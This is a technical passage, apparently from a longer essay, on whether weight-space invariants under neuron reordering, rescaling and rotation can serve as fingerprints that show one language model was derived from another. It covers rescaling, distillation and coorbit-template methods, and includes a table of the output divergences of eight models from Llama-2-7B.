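For two neurons with one weight each, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares determine the weights up to order, so together they are a complete invariant. But when the neurons are nearly identical, this invariant hardly changes if their weights move slightly apart. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (1.01, 0.99), a distance of 0.014, leaves the sum at 2 and raises the sum of squares only from 2 to 2.0002.

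*Invariant Shape Analysis of Surfaces with Spherical Topology* (2026) gives a general version of this result for polynomial invariants that separate all orbits. The paper is about comparing shapes, but its stability theorem holds for any compact group acting linearly, which includes reorderings and rotations. At ordinary points where the invariants change along every direction that leaves the orbit, small differences between orbits produce differences of similar size in the invariants, though this can fail at special points.

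An invariant is bilipschitz if the difference between its values on two orbits is always between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between those orbits. *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) shows that, for a finite group of distance-preserving changes, polynomial invariants can be bilipschitz on the unit sphere only if every change except the identity moves every unit vector. Neuron reorderings fail this condition because swapping two identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged.

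Rescaling causes a separate problem. Let a neuron's up and down weights be (1, 1) in one model and (1, 2) in another, so their products are 1 and 2. Multiplying both up weights by 100 and dividing both down weights by 100 gives (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.02). These pairs are only 0.01 apart, and a larger constant would bring them closer. An invariant has the same value for each model before and after rescaling, so any invariant that distinguishes the two models must change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small distance.

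The examiner can avoid this by balancing the weights first, for example by rescaling every neuron so that its up and down weights have equal length. Balancing the value and output matrices in a similar way leaves only rotations between them. This restores a sensible distance, but it can't undo the changes made by training a badly scaled file. If the down weight is 0.01, a training step that adds 0.01 to it doubles the neuron's contribution.

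Rescaled files also train differently from the original, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that no standard training method avoids this. A guarantee of stability would therefore have to cover training from any file in the source's orbit.

### Could a neural network learn the invariant?

Some researchers build neural networks that take another network's weights as input, with layers designed to respect chosen symmetries. With such a network, the examiner would not have to invent a formula. Tran and colleagues built one for transformers in 2024 and released more than 125,000 small trained transformers to test it on. It was better than the other methods in the comparison at predicting how well the small models generalise.

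That task has little to do with ancestry. The small transformers classify handwritten digits or news topics, and nobody in that work trained the network to recognise derived models. Building symmetry into the network doesn't guarantee that it can tell different models apart, since a network that always outputs zero respects every symmetry.

The missing guarantee is called universality, the ability to approximate every continuous function that respects the symmetries. *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a network that processes gradients, which have simpler symmetries, and describes such results as still unknown for networks that process weights.

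### The same function does not mean the same origin

If we count every output-preserving change as a symmetry, a complete invariant already exists, namely the function that the model computes. Two files have the same function exactly when such a change connects them, by definition. Yet comparing functions is a poor test of descent, because CodeLlama, for one, is further from Llama 2 in its outputs than some independent models are. The next table gives the divergence of eight models from Llama-2-7B in the tests by Zhu and colleagues:

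| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | Log divergence (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | no | −11.10 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | yes | −10.87 |
| Amber | no | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | yes | −10.62 |
| Vicuna v1.1 | no | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | yes | −10.34 |
| Llemma | yes | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | no | −8.38 |

No threshold classifies more than five of the eight models correctly. The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from separate starting weights were even closer to each other, with log divergences between −11.81 and −11.03 at the four checkpoints. None of the four descendants was that close to Llama 2.

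Completeness determines only when two values of an invariant are equal. Further training changes the function a model computes, so an examiner also needs to define when two values are close. The same two models can be close under one complete invariant and far apart under another. For example, CodeLlama's predictions moved a long way from Llama 2's, while its weights stayed recognisably close.

Distillation, by contrast, can bring a model's outputs close to the source's while the weights remain unrelated. In the extreme case, the imitation would match the source exactly on every input. If it also had the same architecture and its weights were not degenerate, some symmetry from a complete list would map the source's weights to the imitation's. No invariant could then distinguish the imitation from a disguised copy.

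*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a related result about activations. Under standard assumptions, models with identical behaviour have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible matrix and an offset. A comparison that ignores such differences therefore couldn't distinguish a model from a perfect imitation of it. Real distillation only approximates the source model, and mostly on ordinary text, so weights can still reveal more about descent than outputs do.

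### The case for optimism

An examiner doesn't need a function that works for every possible weight setting, because the source is a particular trained model with a known architecture, and its weights are very unlikely to happen to be an exceptional case. If mathematicians proved a complete list of symmetries for that architecture, a stable invariant that separates ordinary models might be enough. Newer designs may help. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* argues that rotary positions and grouped queries make a model's weights easier to identify from its function, as a side effect.

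For finite groups of distance-preserving changes, such as reorderings, a function can be both complete and stable. The method fixes a set of random weights, called a template, and computes the largest inner product between the template and any reordering of the model's weights. In the sorting example, let the template's neurons be (1, 1) and (0, 1). Before fine-tuning, one order of the model's neurons gives 3 + 1.01 + 3 = 7.01 and the other gives 3.01, so the value is 7.01. After fine-tuning, it is 6.99. The value cannot jump, because a small change in the weights changes every inner product only a little.

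*G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* (2023) proves that the values for generic templates separate all orbits if there are twice as many templates as weights. A companion paper with the same title (2023) proves that any invariant from this family that separates all orbits is also bilipschitz.

For neuron order, finding the largest inner product is a linear assignment problem, so each value is feasible to compute. But a Llama-2-7B block has 135 million weights, so the theorem requires 270 million templates, each as large as the block.

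Comparing two particular files takes far fewer templates. If neither file is a reordering of the other, a single random template almost surely gives them different values. The values can coincide only if the template is perpendicular to the difference between some reordering of one file and some reordering of the other. There are finitely many such differences and none is zero, so a random template has probability zero of being perpendicular to any of them. But a fine-tuned copy and its source also get different values, so the examiner would still need to know how large a difference to expect.

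### What would have to be proved?

A proof that such a fingerprint works would need at least four parts:

1. A complete list of symmetries for the whole transformer, including the residual stream, the normalisation, the gated MLPs and the attention type in use.
2. Conditions that exclude special weights and that an examiner can check on a real file, such as full-rank heads and no dead or duplicate neurons.
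3. A stability bound for reorderings and continuous rotations together, after balancing, with constants large enough to be useful for billions of weights. The template theorems cover only finite groups.
4. Evidence that independent training runs end far apart by this measure, and that derived models stay close to their source.

The last part is a claim about training, which the algebra of symmetries cannot establish. Zhu and colleagues can still compute exact p-values for some comparisons. They randomly reorder the source model's neurons many times and check how often a reordered version resembles the suspect model as closely as the original does. With 99 reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

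This method fails for any fingerprint that ignores neuron order, because every reordered version gets the same score as the original. Breaking the ties at random gives an uninformative p-value. Zhu and colleagues could not compute a meaningful p-value for output divergence for this reason, and a complete invariant would have the same problem. Estimating its false-match rate would require testing many pairs of models known to be independent, or using a source of randomness in training that the symmetries do not erase.
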